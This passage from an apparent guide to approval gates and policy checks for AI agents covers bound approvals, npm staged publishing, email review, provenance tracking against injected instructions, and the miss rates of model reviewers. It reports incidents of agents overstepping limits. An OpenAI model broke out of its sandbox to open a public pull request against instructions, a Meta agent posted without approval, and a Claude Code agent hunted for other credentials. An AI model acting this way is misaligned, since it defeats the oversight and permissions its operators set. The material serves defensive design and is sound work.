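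This check detects only changes made through Terraform. If a colleague alters a disk through the cloud provider's website, or copies live data onto it, the serial number stays the same and Terraform will still apply the saved plan. The check also misses a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it doesn't change the state. The gate should query the provider again just before running any plan that destroys something.

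Many teams lose the benefit of a saved plan by accident. Their automation shows a plan while colleagues review a proposed change, but after they accept it, the automation runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, which calculates and applies a new plan that nobody has read. The new plan is usually identical to the first, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. An agent that prepares infrastructure changes should produce a plan file and have no permission to apply it. The service that applies the file should compare its digest with the approved one. Plan files can contain passwords in plain text, so they need the same protection as other secrets.

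### What a reviewer of a protected environment approves

Teams that deploy from GitHub often use its protected environments. A GitHub workflow is a list of jobs that run automatically, such as building, testing and then deploying a program. If a job names an environment with required reviewers, GitHub pauses the job and withholds the environment's secrets, such as the production server's password, until one of the reviewers approves.

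The gate is effective because GitHub withholds the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves the job, but the approval is less specific than the reviewer may think. It allows one job in one workflow run to start and use those secrets. The run belongs to a particular commit, so the source code and the job's instructions are normally fixed, but GitHub doesn't check what those instructions deploy. If they fetch `shop:latest` or calculate a fresh Terraform plan, the approval covers whichever image or plan the job gets when it runs.

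A job can wait up to 30 days for review before GitHub cancels it. A reviewer working through a backlog could therefore approve a three-week-old run, and if the deployment script doesn't check which version is running, it will overwrite any newer version in production.

Only one reviewer has to approve a run, even if the team has listed six. By default, that reviewer can be the person who started the run, though an administrator can change this setting. If an agent starts runs from a developer's account, the developer can still act as a check on the agent, as long as the agent has no credentials that would let it submit the approval itself.

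With a few workflow changes, a team can close most of the gap between what a reviewer approves and what gets deployed. An earlier job builds the artifact and records its digest. The summary shown to the reviewer includes the digest, the configuration, the migration and the version now running. The deployment job takes the digest as a fixed input, and the production system accepts only that digest. The reviewer presses the same button as before, but the approval now applies to a specific artifact.

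### Agents that lose approval before a release

Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do when someone withdraws approval for a release while the agents are still working on it. The agents ran on OpenHands and fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Each agent edited the code, ran tests, made a commit and asked a release service to publish it. The service and its repository were outside the agent's sandbox.

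The service had separate approvals for production and staging. The production approval specified the exact commit and the version that production was expected to have at that moment. The release instructions included a command for checking an approval's status and a direction to publish to staging if the agent lost its production approval.

In the unprotected condition, the service checked only that production was still at the expected version. In the protected condition, it also checked that the approval had not changed, in the same indivisible step as the publication. Five models did each task twice under each condition. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed the work reliably, and together they account for 12 runs per condition.

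| Condition | Result in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Approval stays valid, protected | 12 authorised releases to production |
| Approval withdrawn silently, version check only | 12 unauthorised releases to production |
| Approval withdrawn silently, protected | 11 releases to staging, 1 run that stopped |
| Approval withdrawn visibly, protected | 12 releases to staging |

As in the ticket tests, a version check alone couldn't detect the withdrawal, which was the only thing wrong with the 12 unauthorised releases. The code passed its tests, the commit was the approved one and production was at the expected version, so a team that checked only these things would have missed the problem.

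None of the three models used the status command before its first attempt to publish, although the instructions named it, so they learned of the withdrawal only when the service refused. They then sensibly sent the finished fix to staging, where colleagues could examine it and approve it again. This is a practical argument for strict gates, because it shows that a refusal need not waste an hour of an agent's work.

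The agents' instructions described this fallback. The study didn't test what agents would do without those instructions; they might stop, ask, or look for another way to finish. The fallback was safe only because staging had its own approval and couldn't affect production. If staging shared a database with production, or if releases to staging were automatically promoted to production, the same fallback would let an agent bypass the production gate.

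The other two models, Qwen and Gemma, provide little evidence because they published in only 2 of their 32 runs, and 22 runs ended when the agent reached its request limit. Two tasks and three capable models are too few to predict how often agents in general would accept a refusal. The evidence about the service is stronger, because the protected check stopped every release to production that had lost its approval and let through all 12 that still had one.

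## Approval gates for publication and external communication

Backups and rollbacks can limit the damage from a mistaken deletion or deployment, but they can't recall a file that strangers have already copied. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the product's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, and that copies spread across GitHub within hours. According to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), GitHub removed thousands of copies at Anthropic's request. The request also affected repositories Anthropic hadn't meant to include, so the company scaled it back. Anthropic blamed human error, and neither article mentions an agent in the release, but an agent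 that publishes packages could make the same mistake.

Publication also differs from deletion because its effect depends on who reads the material. A list of customer complaints is harmless in a support team's private channel and damaging on the company's website, so the audience is part of the target.

Internal posts can also cause harm. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes how an engineer asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised employees could access sensitive company and user data. Deleting the post would not have closed that access. Meta said nobody misused user data.

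### What a publication approval should fix

- Content: the exact text and images, or a digest of the finished file. If a program builds a page from a template, the approval should cover the finished page.
- Account: the identity under which the material appears.
- Destination: the website, repository, registry or channel, recorded by its permanent identifier.
- Visibility: the setting that controls access, such as private, unlisted or public.
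- Audience: the people who have access under that setting. A private channel stays private when somebody adds a supplier to it, but its audience has changed.
- Version: the revision to publish and the one it replaces.
- Linked and bundled files: everything that readers receive with the content or can open from it.

Linked files are easy to overlook because their content is stored elsewhere and can change later. Trusted code can open every link without a password, as a stranger would, and list the results on the approval card. This check might well have found the archive that Anthropic's debugging file linked to.

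### Making a private repository public

On GitHub, changing one setting makes a private repository public. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* explains that everyone can then see the code, copy (fork) the repository, and read the history and logs of its automated jobs. Making the repository private again leaves existing public forks public.

Before a user changes a repository's visibility, GitHub's website asks them to confirm that they have the right repository and have read the effects. An agent that makes the change through GitHub's API skips these screens, so the approval gate has to supply the information. "Make `billing-tools` public" isn't enough for an approver to decide on, because Git keeps old versions of files and a password removed two years ago may still be in the history. The approval card should also show the number of branches and commits, the results of a search for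 passwords and personal data, and whether old job logs will become visible.

The approval should also record the commit at the tip of every branch. If a colleague uploads customer data after the approval, the same request to change the visibility would also publish that data. The gate can briefly block uploads, compare the branches with the approved commits, and change the setting if they match.

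Once a repository is made public, every later upload to it is public too, so the approval in effect covers files that nobody has written yet. GitHub also disables push rulesets, which block certain uploads, when a repository becomes public. A team that relies on them needs a replacement first.

Copying an approved snapshot into a new public repository is often safer than making the existing repository public. The approver then judges a fixed set of files, and the old history and logs stay private. Some open-source projects want to publish their history, but a company that only wants to share a tool rarely needs to. Organisations can also let only owners change a repository's visibility, which prevents an agent with an ordinary member's access from doing so.

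### Releasing a software package

npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, now has an approval step of its own. Ordinarily, a new version is available to everyone as soon as a developer publishes it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), dated 22 May, announced the general release of an alternative. A developer or an automated build uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity such as a code or a passkey.

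npm's *Staged publishing* describes three steps:

1. The build system runs `npm stage publish`, which doesn't require 2FA.
2. A maintainer reviews the package. The website lists its name, version, publisher, digest and tag (a label such as `latest`, which determines the version people get by default), and the maintainer can download the package to inspect it.
3. The maintainer approves or rejects it with 2FA.

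Staged publishing on npm comes close to an exact approval, because the package already exists when the maintainer reviews it and a later build can't add other files. npm also prevents anyone from changing the tag after staging, or from publishing another package under the same name and version while the first one waits. But the approval command contains only the identifier of the queue entry, so a maintainer can copy it from an agent's message and approve the package without opening the entry to check it.

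The ordinary publishing route stays open unless the project closes it. npm recommends limiting automated workflows to staging and blocking publication that uses access tokens. It cautions that staged publishing alone doesn't make an account more secure. Approval requires 2FA even with an access token that normally bypasses it, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. GitHub advises maintainers to approve from a trusted device, which matters if an agent runs on the maintainer's usual computer and could read 2FA codes there.

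Staging a new package on npm makes its name public, because npm immediately publishes an empty-looking placeholder under that name with the version `0.0.0-stage`. The package's contents stay hidden, but a company with an unannounced product should still require approval before staging.

npm is also gradually introducing a feature that lets maintainers approve up to 100 packages with a single 2FA check. Each release succeeds or fails separately, and npm doesn't reverse the successful ones if others fail. If two packages only work together, users may get one without the other.

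Verdaccio, a registry that companies can run themselves, offers similar commands. Verdaccio's *Staged publishing* explains that the interface asks for confirmation because approvals and rejections can't be undone. Staging and 2FA are independent in Verdaccio, so a team that hasn't enabled 2FA should make sure its agent can't use a maintainer's login.

All of this might not have stopped the Claude Code leak, since a maintainer can approve the exact digest of a package that contains the wrong file. A list of files added since the last version would have given the reviewer a better chance of noticing it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and the team had done one incorrectly. Anthropic responded by improving the automation, which seems right because code can compare every package with a list of permitted files.

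### Posting from an organisation's account

An online shop's card payments fail, then start working again at 10:00. The shop's agent drafts a post saying "Card payments are working again", and the communications manager approves it for publication at 10:30. Payments fail again at 10:20. If the publishing program checks only that the text and account match the approval, it will publish a false statement. It should also check the payment system just before posting and hold the post if there is a fault.

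The shop may also have a main account with 200,000 followers and a support account with 3,000, so the card should name the account. It should also show whether the post is new or a reply, since a reply usually reaches fewer people. Many social networks add a title and picture from the linked page, so the manager should see this preview too.

Some premises of an approval can't be checked automatically. For example, a cheerful advertisement may be unsuitable an hour after a fatal accident in the same town. Keeping the delay between approval and posting short helps, and so does letting anyone on the team pause the queue.

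### OpenAI's model and the public pull request

An approval gate covers only the publication routes that pass through it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

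OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened a public pull request, a proposal to change a project's code.

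OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, after finding that its models became worse at this.
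- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since. These are OpenAI's findings about its own model, and it doesn't publish the detection rates.

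None of the four changes is an approval gate for publishing. An approval request inside the sandbox would have been weak protection against a model that found a way out. A stronger design would keep the credentials for posting to GitHub in a separate service that publishes only approved content. The model could not then have opened the pull request with network access alone.

### What an email approval should fix

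| Field | What the approval records | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every address, including copies and blind copies | An outsider receives the message unnoticed |
| Mailing lists | The list's address and its current members | Somebody adds a journalist to the list before the message goes out |
| Sender identity | The address, the displayed name and the reply address | A personal opinion appears to come from the legal department |
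| Subject and body | The finished text, in every format sent | The plain-text version still contains a sentence that the formatted one omits |
| Attachments | The name and digest of each file | A colleague replaces `offer.pdf` with a new draft |
| Links | The full destination and who can open it | The link opens a folder of other clients' files |
| Sending time | An exact time or a latest time | An offer that ends on Friday arrives on Monday |

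The extra recipient that all 15 models missed in the agent's description belongs in the first row. Mailing lists are harder because a list's members can change while its name stays the same. Trusted code can make the approval exact by replacing the list with its members' individual addresses. It usually can't look up the members of a list that another organisation runs, and the card should state that plainly.

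### One edited sentence

A customer, Nadia Berg, receives a damaged lamp. The agent drafts a reply: "We are sorry about the damage. We will refund €80 by Friday." The company requires a manager's approval for any promised refund above €100. Tom reviews the message, sees that the lamp cost €180, and corrects the amount.

| Version | Promised refund | Digest | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
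| The agent's draft | €80 | `a41c…` | Tom |
| Tom's edit | €180 | `f90b…` | Tom and a manager |

If the program executes the call it saved before the edit, Nadia gets the offer that Tom rejected. If it sends the new text under the old approval, the manager never sees a promise they needed to approve. If it returns the edit to the agent and asks for a new draft, the model might change something else, such as the date.

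Like any edited request, Tom's version is a new action, so trusted code should rerun every check on his exact words, and both approvals should cover `f90b…`. This doesn't have to add a click, because the program can let Tom edit first and then press a single approval button once the checks have finished on the text he sees.

The edit can also conflict with another action. If the agent has already prepared an €80 refund in the payment system, Nadia will receive less than the edited email states. The gate should hold the email until the two amounts match.

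### Replies, bulk mail and personalised messages

Mail programs usually include earlier messages below a reply, so adding one person to the conversation can disclose months of correspondence. The approval card should show the quoted text and mark anyone who wasn't on the previous message. The approval should also identify the message being answered. If a customer writes "Never mind, I found it" before the reply goes out, the gate should hold the reply and require a new approval.

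An approver cannot read 5,000 nearly identical messages in a bulk mailing, but can judge the template, the rule that selects the recipients and the data that fills the blanks. The program produces every finished message in advance and records a digest of the whole set. The card should show the number of recipients and the messages most likely to be wrong, such as those with an empty name or the largest amount. Code should check that each address and account balance come from the same customer record, because if one spreadsheet column shifts by a row, every customer could receive somebody else's balance in a message that looks correct. Sending the first 50 messages and waiting an hour before sending the rest would limit the damage from an unforeseen mistake.

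Some templates contain passages that only certain people receive, such as a discount for customers of more than five years. The approver needs to see at least one finished message for every combination of passages that occurs. If a language model writes each message from scratch, there is no template to approve, so the company can either review every message or limit the model to choosing among passages that somebody has already approved.

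### Approving a draft, approving the sending, or allowing time to cancel

| Method | What the person accepts | What can still change | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft approval | The text | Recipients, attachments, time and often the text itself | Nothing goes out |
| Approval of sending | The complete message | Nothing that the approval records | Nothing goes out |
| Cancellation window | Nothing in advance | Nothing, if the program has fixed the message | The message goes out |

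Approving a draft works well when a person later opens the message and sends it themselves. If the agent can send approved drafts, it needs a second approval for the complete message.

A cancellation window delays a message and then sends it unless somebody objects. AWS recommends that approval workflows typically do the opposite and block an action when no reviewer responds in time. Gmail lets people undo sending for up to 30 seconds. That helps someone who notices a typo just after pressing Send, but not someone in a meeting who doesn't know that an agent has written to a client.

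An hour's delay would be more useful for an agent's routine messages. As with delayed deletion, the agent must not be able to shorten the wait, and the hour should begin only once the person has received the notice. Even then, a delay suits messages that would do little harm if nobody checked them. A delay is also sensible after approval, because people sometimes notice a mistake just after they agree.

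### What current email agents display

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that, outside automatic mode, Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message. In automatic mode, Claude can send a message without asking unless an automated check flags it or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On business plans, owners decide whether members can turn off approval requests. The documentation doesn't specify which parts of the email the approval request displays.

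ChatGPT shows an approval card that describes the app and the proposed action, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The user can decline, allow the action once, or in some cases allow later actions too. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review. "Always allow" isn't available for actions that require this review, or to members of managed workspaces.

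iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* describes an editable draft with a box for the address, the subject and the full text, followed by a dialog showing what ChatGPT plans to send. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter had to click "Details" to review the exact email before clicking "Allow". ChatGPT couldn't send attachments in that test. Putting the message behind a click is a weakness if the user hasn't just read the same text in the draft. The dialog should always show at least the recipients.

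Coworker, a workplace assistant, lets the user edit the fields on a draft action's card and then click "Execute" or "Dismiss". Coworker's *Understanding Draft Actions for write operations* also describes an "Execute All" button, which appears when two or more actions are waiting. If those actions are external emails, the button would make it easy to read one and approve others unread.

### Whether a person must read every message

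If someone has to read every message, check the figures and open the attachments, the agent saves them only the typing. Users complain about having to review even minor actions. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes having to approve the same kind of update to project notes every time and asks for narrower approval requests, such as a confirmation that lasts 30 minutes.

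A company can require approval only for messages that go to new recipients, make commitments or include sensitive attachments. If only 10 of an agent's 60 daily messages meet one of these conditions, the reviewer has far less to read and a reason to look closely at each.

How well this works depends on whether code can recognise the conditions. A new recipient is the easiest condition to recognise, and the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues already flags it. But an address that somebody approved by mistake counts as familiar from then on, and flagging new recipients doesn't stop an agent from sending one client's contract to another when both addresses are familiar.

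A rule for attachments can catch that mistake if each file carries its client's name. The program compares that name with the recipient and requests approval when they differ or the name is missing. The rule must also cover links to shared files, or an agent can disclose the same contract without attaching anything.

Commitments are the hardest content to detect automatically. Code can find amounts and dates, but "we will take care of the repair" contains neither and could still cost the company thousands. A language model would catch many such sentences but miss some. It is therefore safer to define which messages may go out without review, such as fixed messages under a bounded grant, than to try to list every dangerous one. AWS similarly recommends excluding higher-risk operations from standing permissions or having someone reconfirm those permissions at set intervals. A person should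 review any message the program can't classify.

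## Independent policy checks

A policy check tests a proposed action against rules written beforehand. It runs in a program outside the agent, examines the actual request, and can refuse the action regardless of what the agent claimed or the approver clicked. Binding only ensures that the action matches the approval, so if a tired developer approves deleting the wrong disk, `staging-2`, binding lets the deletion through. A rule against deleting a disk that a server is using would stop it even if nobody noticed the mistake.

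### The order of decisions

1. Put the action in standard form. The check should use the same effect descriptor as the approval. If it used the agent's own text, a rule about `/srv/data` would miss `/srv/app/../data`.
2. Apply the deny rules. If one matches, the program refuses the action and nobody receives an approval request.
3. Allow the action or require approval, according to the remaining rules. If no rule covers the action, the program refuses it or asks a person.
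4. Check again after an approval or an edit, because the request, the facts or the rules may have changed in the meantime. This check and the change itself should be one indivisible step.
5. Execute the request that passed.
6. Record the descriptor, the version of the policy, the rule that decided the case and the result. Refusals belong in the record too.

If the program applies its deny rules before asking for approval, the approver only has to review requests that can run. An approver who says yes and then sees the program block the action may also conclude that their answers don't matter.

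Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, suggests also recording whether the approval could have stopped the action. Some systems hold an action until a person answers, while others only learn about it after it has run, and both might be logged as "reviewed". Wang also includes the destination's visibility and the account in the policy's inputs. In a test with 96 recorded actions, decisions got worse when Wang removed this information.

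### Why an approval should not override a deny rule

A policy check is meant to stop a dangerous action when the human approver fails to, so it can't depend on the approver's click. If one click can override a deny rule, the rule is only a warning and protects no better than the person who reads it. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers blocked a clearly dangerous command.

The approver may also lack authority over part of the action. For example, a developer may be authorized to approve a deployment but not to decide that customer data may leave the company. Agenra, a policy language described below, separates these decisions. A person can approve an exact email, but their approval doesn't change the classification of its data, so the program still won't send a confidential report.

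The main objection is that rules are sometimes wrong. For example, a company may need to immediately delete a disk that contains leaked passwords, even though a server is using it. The rule's owner can then add an exception for that one deletion, with an expiry time, and the request goes through the ordinary approval step. In a small team, the rule's owner may also be the approver, but changing a rule takes more thought than clicking "allow".

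According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This prevents an agent from doing harm through one careless approval, though a determined user can still cause it.

Deny rules should therefore cover only actions that are almost always wrong. Anything that is often right should go to an approver.

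### One rule for each kind of action

These rules, in a simplified notation, cover the four kinds of action:

```
deny delete_volume  if a server is using the volume
deny deploy         if environment = production
                    and image.digest is not in staging_tests_passed
deny publish        if document.type = "results"
                    and publication_time < document.release_time
deny send_email     if refund.amount > order.price
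```

| Action | Request that passes | Request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `staging-old`, which no server is using | `staging-2`, which a server is using |
| Deployment | `shop@sha256:8f3c…`, which passed its tests in staging | `shop@sha256:b921…`, a newer build that nobody has tested |
| Publication | Quarterly results at 07:00 on 5 November, the official release time | The same results at 18:00 on 4 November |
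| External email | A promise to refund €180 for Nadia Berg's €180 lamp | A promise to refund €1,800 for the same lamp |

The email rule has to run again on Tom's edited version, because he might type an extra zero while correcting the amount.

The publication rule needs two checks for a different reason. A manager may approve the results in the afternoon for release the next morning, so the program should check the scheduled time first, and then the actual time when it publishes.

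Every fact in these rules has to come from a trusted source: the cloud provider, the test system, the company's calendar or the order system. If the agent could fill in `staging_tests_passed` itself, the rule would add no protection.

The four rules don't replace the approver. `staging-old` would pass them even if it held the only copy of something valuable, and the results could come out on time with a wrong number.

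### Faramesh: a boundary in front of every action

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system that puts most of this sequence into one component, called the action authorization boundary. Its decision is a function of three things:

`B(A, P, S) → permit, defer or deny`

`A` is the action in standard form, `P` is the policy, and `S` is the relevant state, such as the budget spent and the approvals given. "Defer" means that the action waits for a person. If the policy is missing or the check fails for technical reasons, the action does not run.

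When Faramesh permits an action, it issues a signed token containing the action's digest and an expiry time. The program that executes actions rejects any action without a matching token. Without this requirement, the agent could bypass the policy check.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one workstation. Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.61. Ten thousand requests with the same meaning all produced the same digest, and in 200 simulated failures the system never let an action through. When 64 parallel workers sent the same request a million times, the request never ran twice.

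The system's own developer ran these tests, using an executing program built for them. They show that the mechanism can be fast and consistent, but not that companies can put every route to their real services behind it. The million duplicates also raise a practical question. A customer may want to place the same order twice, so the descriptor needs a field, such as an order number, that distinguishes an intended repeat from an accidental one.

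Converting actions to a standard form can also introduce errors. Fatmi treats the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls as the same action. This makes rules easier to write, but a program has to interpret the sentence, and it can misinterpret it and still produce a consistent digest. Fatmi leaves what the user intended outside the system's scope.

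### Narrow credentials

The executing service already makes its own policy check when it compares a request with the permissions of the attached credentials. A narrow credential makes this a useful second control. If a token can only add and remove web domains, the cloud provider will reject any attempt to delete a volume with it, regardless of what the agent intended or who approved the request.

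Owners can narrow a credential by operation, object, time or amount. The operation is often the most important of these, as it was at PocketOS.

Broader credentials must also be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. The agent should have no usable credential for high-impact actions. The gate can hold the credential instead, or issue one that works for a single approved action.

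If a narrow credential covers two objects, such as `staging-old` and `staging-2`, choosing between them still requires a rule or a person.

### Agenra: rules that remember earlier actions

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for rules that depend on what the agent has already done. In its main example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a confidential report once. A trusted program called `Sanitize` selects the parts that may leave the company, and Alice's address must match the one in a designated directory. The application can also require a person to approve the exact email.

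| What the agent tries to send | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The output of `Sanitize`, to Alice | Allow | It meets every rule |
| The original report, to Alice | Refuse | The data is confidential |
| A second email, even if the first one failed | Refuse | The agent has used its one attempt |
| Public text from another program, to Alice | Refuse | The text didn't come from `Sanitize` |
| An edited summary, under the earlier approval | Refuse | The approval was for different text |
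| An identical summary that `Sanitize` produced again, under the earlier approval | Refuse | The approval was for the earlier copy |

The last refusal seems too strict, because Alice would receive exactly the text that the person approved. It causes one unnecessary approval request and prevents no harm in this example.

Agenra's decision-making code is written in Lean, and the researchers proved properties of it. One proof shows that an email that needs approval goes out only if it passes the other rules and uses up an unused approval for that exact call. The proofs don't cover the Python program that translates the policy and runs the tools, and they assume that only one call runs at a time.

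Agenra also addresses the problem that giving an agent more permission can stop it from doing its job. Suppose the policy lists two permissions, first one deletion of file B and then one deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because the monitor uses the first one that fits. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B after A, but it can now delete A twice.

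Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a policy change breaks any existing workflow. Of 51 policy changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. Certification does not show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two keeps every workflow working but also allows a second email.

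A separate tool searches for harmful sequences of calls. It explored all sequences of up to six steps in under a second, but took about two and a half minutes for eight steps, which limits it to small tasks.

In tests with agents under prepared attacks, an unprotected Qwen model sent the original report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model did so in 1. Agenra prevented all of these, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand for this one task. Qwen finished only 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes 10, with or without protection. Maintenance is the better argument for a policy language, because a tool can check changes to declared rules more easily than changes to ordinary code.

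### Where a parameter came from

An approval can cover the exact value of a parameter even when that value came from a stranger. Suppose an email that appears to be from a supplier asks the company to send its order confirmations to a new address. The agent copies the address into the recipient field, the approval card shows it correctly, and the approver accepts it. The program then sends the message to that address, although nobody has checked whether the email's sender had the right to choose it.

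A provenance check tracks where each value came from and refuses the action if untrusted text determined something important. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this problem authority laundering, because information that should only inform a decision ends up determining it.

The design, called CXI, divides the fields of a tool call into groups. Protected fields are those that select or authorise an effect, such as the operation, the recipient, the file path or the approval status. The basic rule is:

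`W ↛ X   unless   W → D → X`

`W` is text that outsiders can write or influence, `X` is a protected field, and `D` is a typed release. In a typed release, trusted code extracts one value from the untrusted text, checks it, and allows its use in one specific field.

For example, an agent may need the name of a failed file from a software test log so it can repair the file. Trusted code can confirm that the path is inside the project and allow it in the `file_path` field. Text from the log can't determine which tool runs, and a line that reads "approved" can't fill the approval field. The agent may still quote the log in a comment, where the text has no authority.

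CXI tracks what influenced a choice as well as where its text came from. If the log caused the agent to select a tool, the choice counts as untrusted even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. The rule also applies to the decision to act at all, so untrusted text can't trigger a retry or a second payment.

Some content has to depend on untrusted text, as a bug fix depends on the bug report. In such cases, a trusted program works out the exact file changes and decides whether to authorise them. The gate then ties the fields, those changes and a single-use permission to one record of the action, and runs the action only if all of them match.

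Santos-Grueiro tested CXI in 400 coding runs and found no case in which an unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 231 |
| The system couldn't parse the agent's output | 73 |
| Nothing authorised the proposed effect | 61 |
| The action ran but didn't solve the task | 35 |

The security result depends on the policies, which the researcher wrote for these tests, and on checking every route by which the agent can cause an effect. When the model runs on another company's servers, CXI cannot observe what influenced the model's choices, so it gives the component that fills a protected field only trusted information and released values.

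For comparison, a check that tested only whether a call was correctly formatted let unauthorised actions through in all 192 test cases, because a stranger's address is formatted like any other.

A team without such a system can still show on its approval cards where a value came from. A note such as "New address, taken from an email received today" gives the approver a reason to phone the supplier, which the address alone does not.

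### A model as the reviewer

Code can't easily decide whether "clean up my branches" permits an agent to delete copies on a shared server, so some products give such questions to another model. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can read, search and edit files inside the project without review. The reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. When a user enters this mode, the program suspends saved permissions that would let almost any command skip review.

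The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but in Anthropic's original design it doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. However, it also leaves the reviewer without some context. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

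Anthropic has since added some facts from the environment to the reviewer's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes in Git, the reviewer receives the repository's current status. Before the agent uploads code, the reviewer receives the destination's visibility (public or private).

A review has up to two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and tends to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model examines the same request again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

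| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product much less annoying, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

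In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, it took a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Unbound approvals allow the same error, in which consent for one thing is applied to another.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer way. Control returns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the program ends the session.

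Results from outside tests are mixed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on artificial attacks. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead the agent succeeded in automatic mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, since on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

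AmPermBench, by Ji and colleagues, uses deliberately ambiguous requests, so it is more relevant to the misses that Anthropic found. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites it as evidence that automated permission systems miss some actions that exceed what the user allowed.

### Rules that users write themselves

Companies can pay someone to write policies, but private users have to write their own. Yan's experiment simulated a day with an assistant to test whether user-written policies protect these users. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting data in August 2026 from 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. The assistant took 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went too far, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and publicly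 announcing that the user was travelling.

Participants either decided on every action, decided only on the ones an automated reviewer passed to them, or chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
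| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The difference between people who wrote their own rules and those who decided on every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer requests, but the study found no reliable saving in time. They could save time over a longer period, since people write them only once.

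Most of the rules only postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 and "never" for only 16. Every action that read private information went too far, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything acceptable, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that all of these actions would go too far, and a permanent ban on reading private messages may have seemed excessive.

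The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions, but it could not refuse them, and people then approved nearly half. Even an accurate check loses much of its value if it can only refer actions to someone who tends to approve them.

It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more of the requests they saw. They may have felt already protected by the system, but Yan didn't test this. They also saw only the requests that their own rules sent them. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result.

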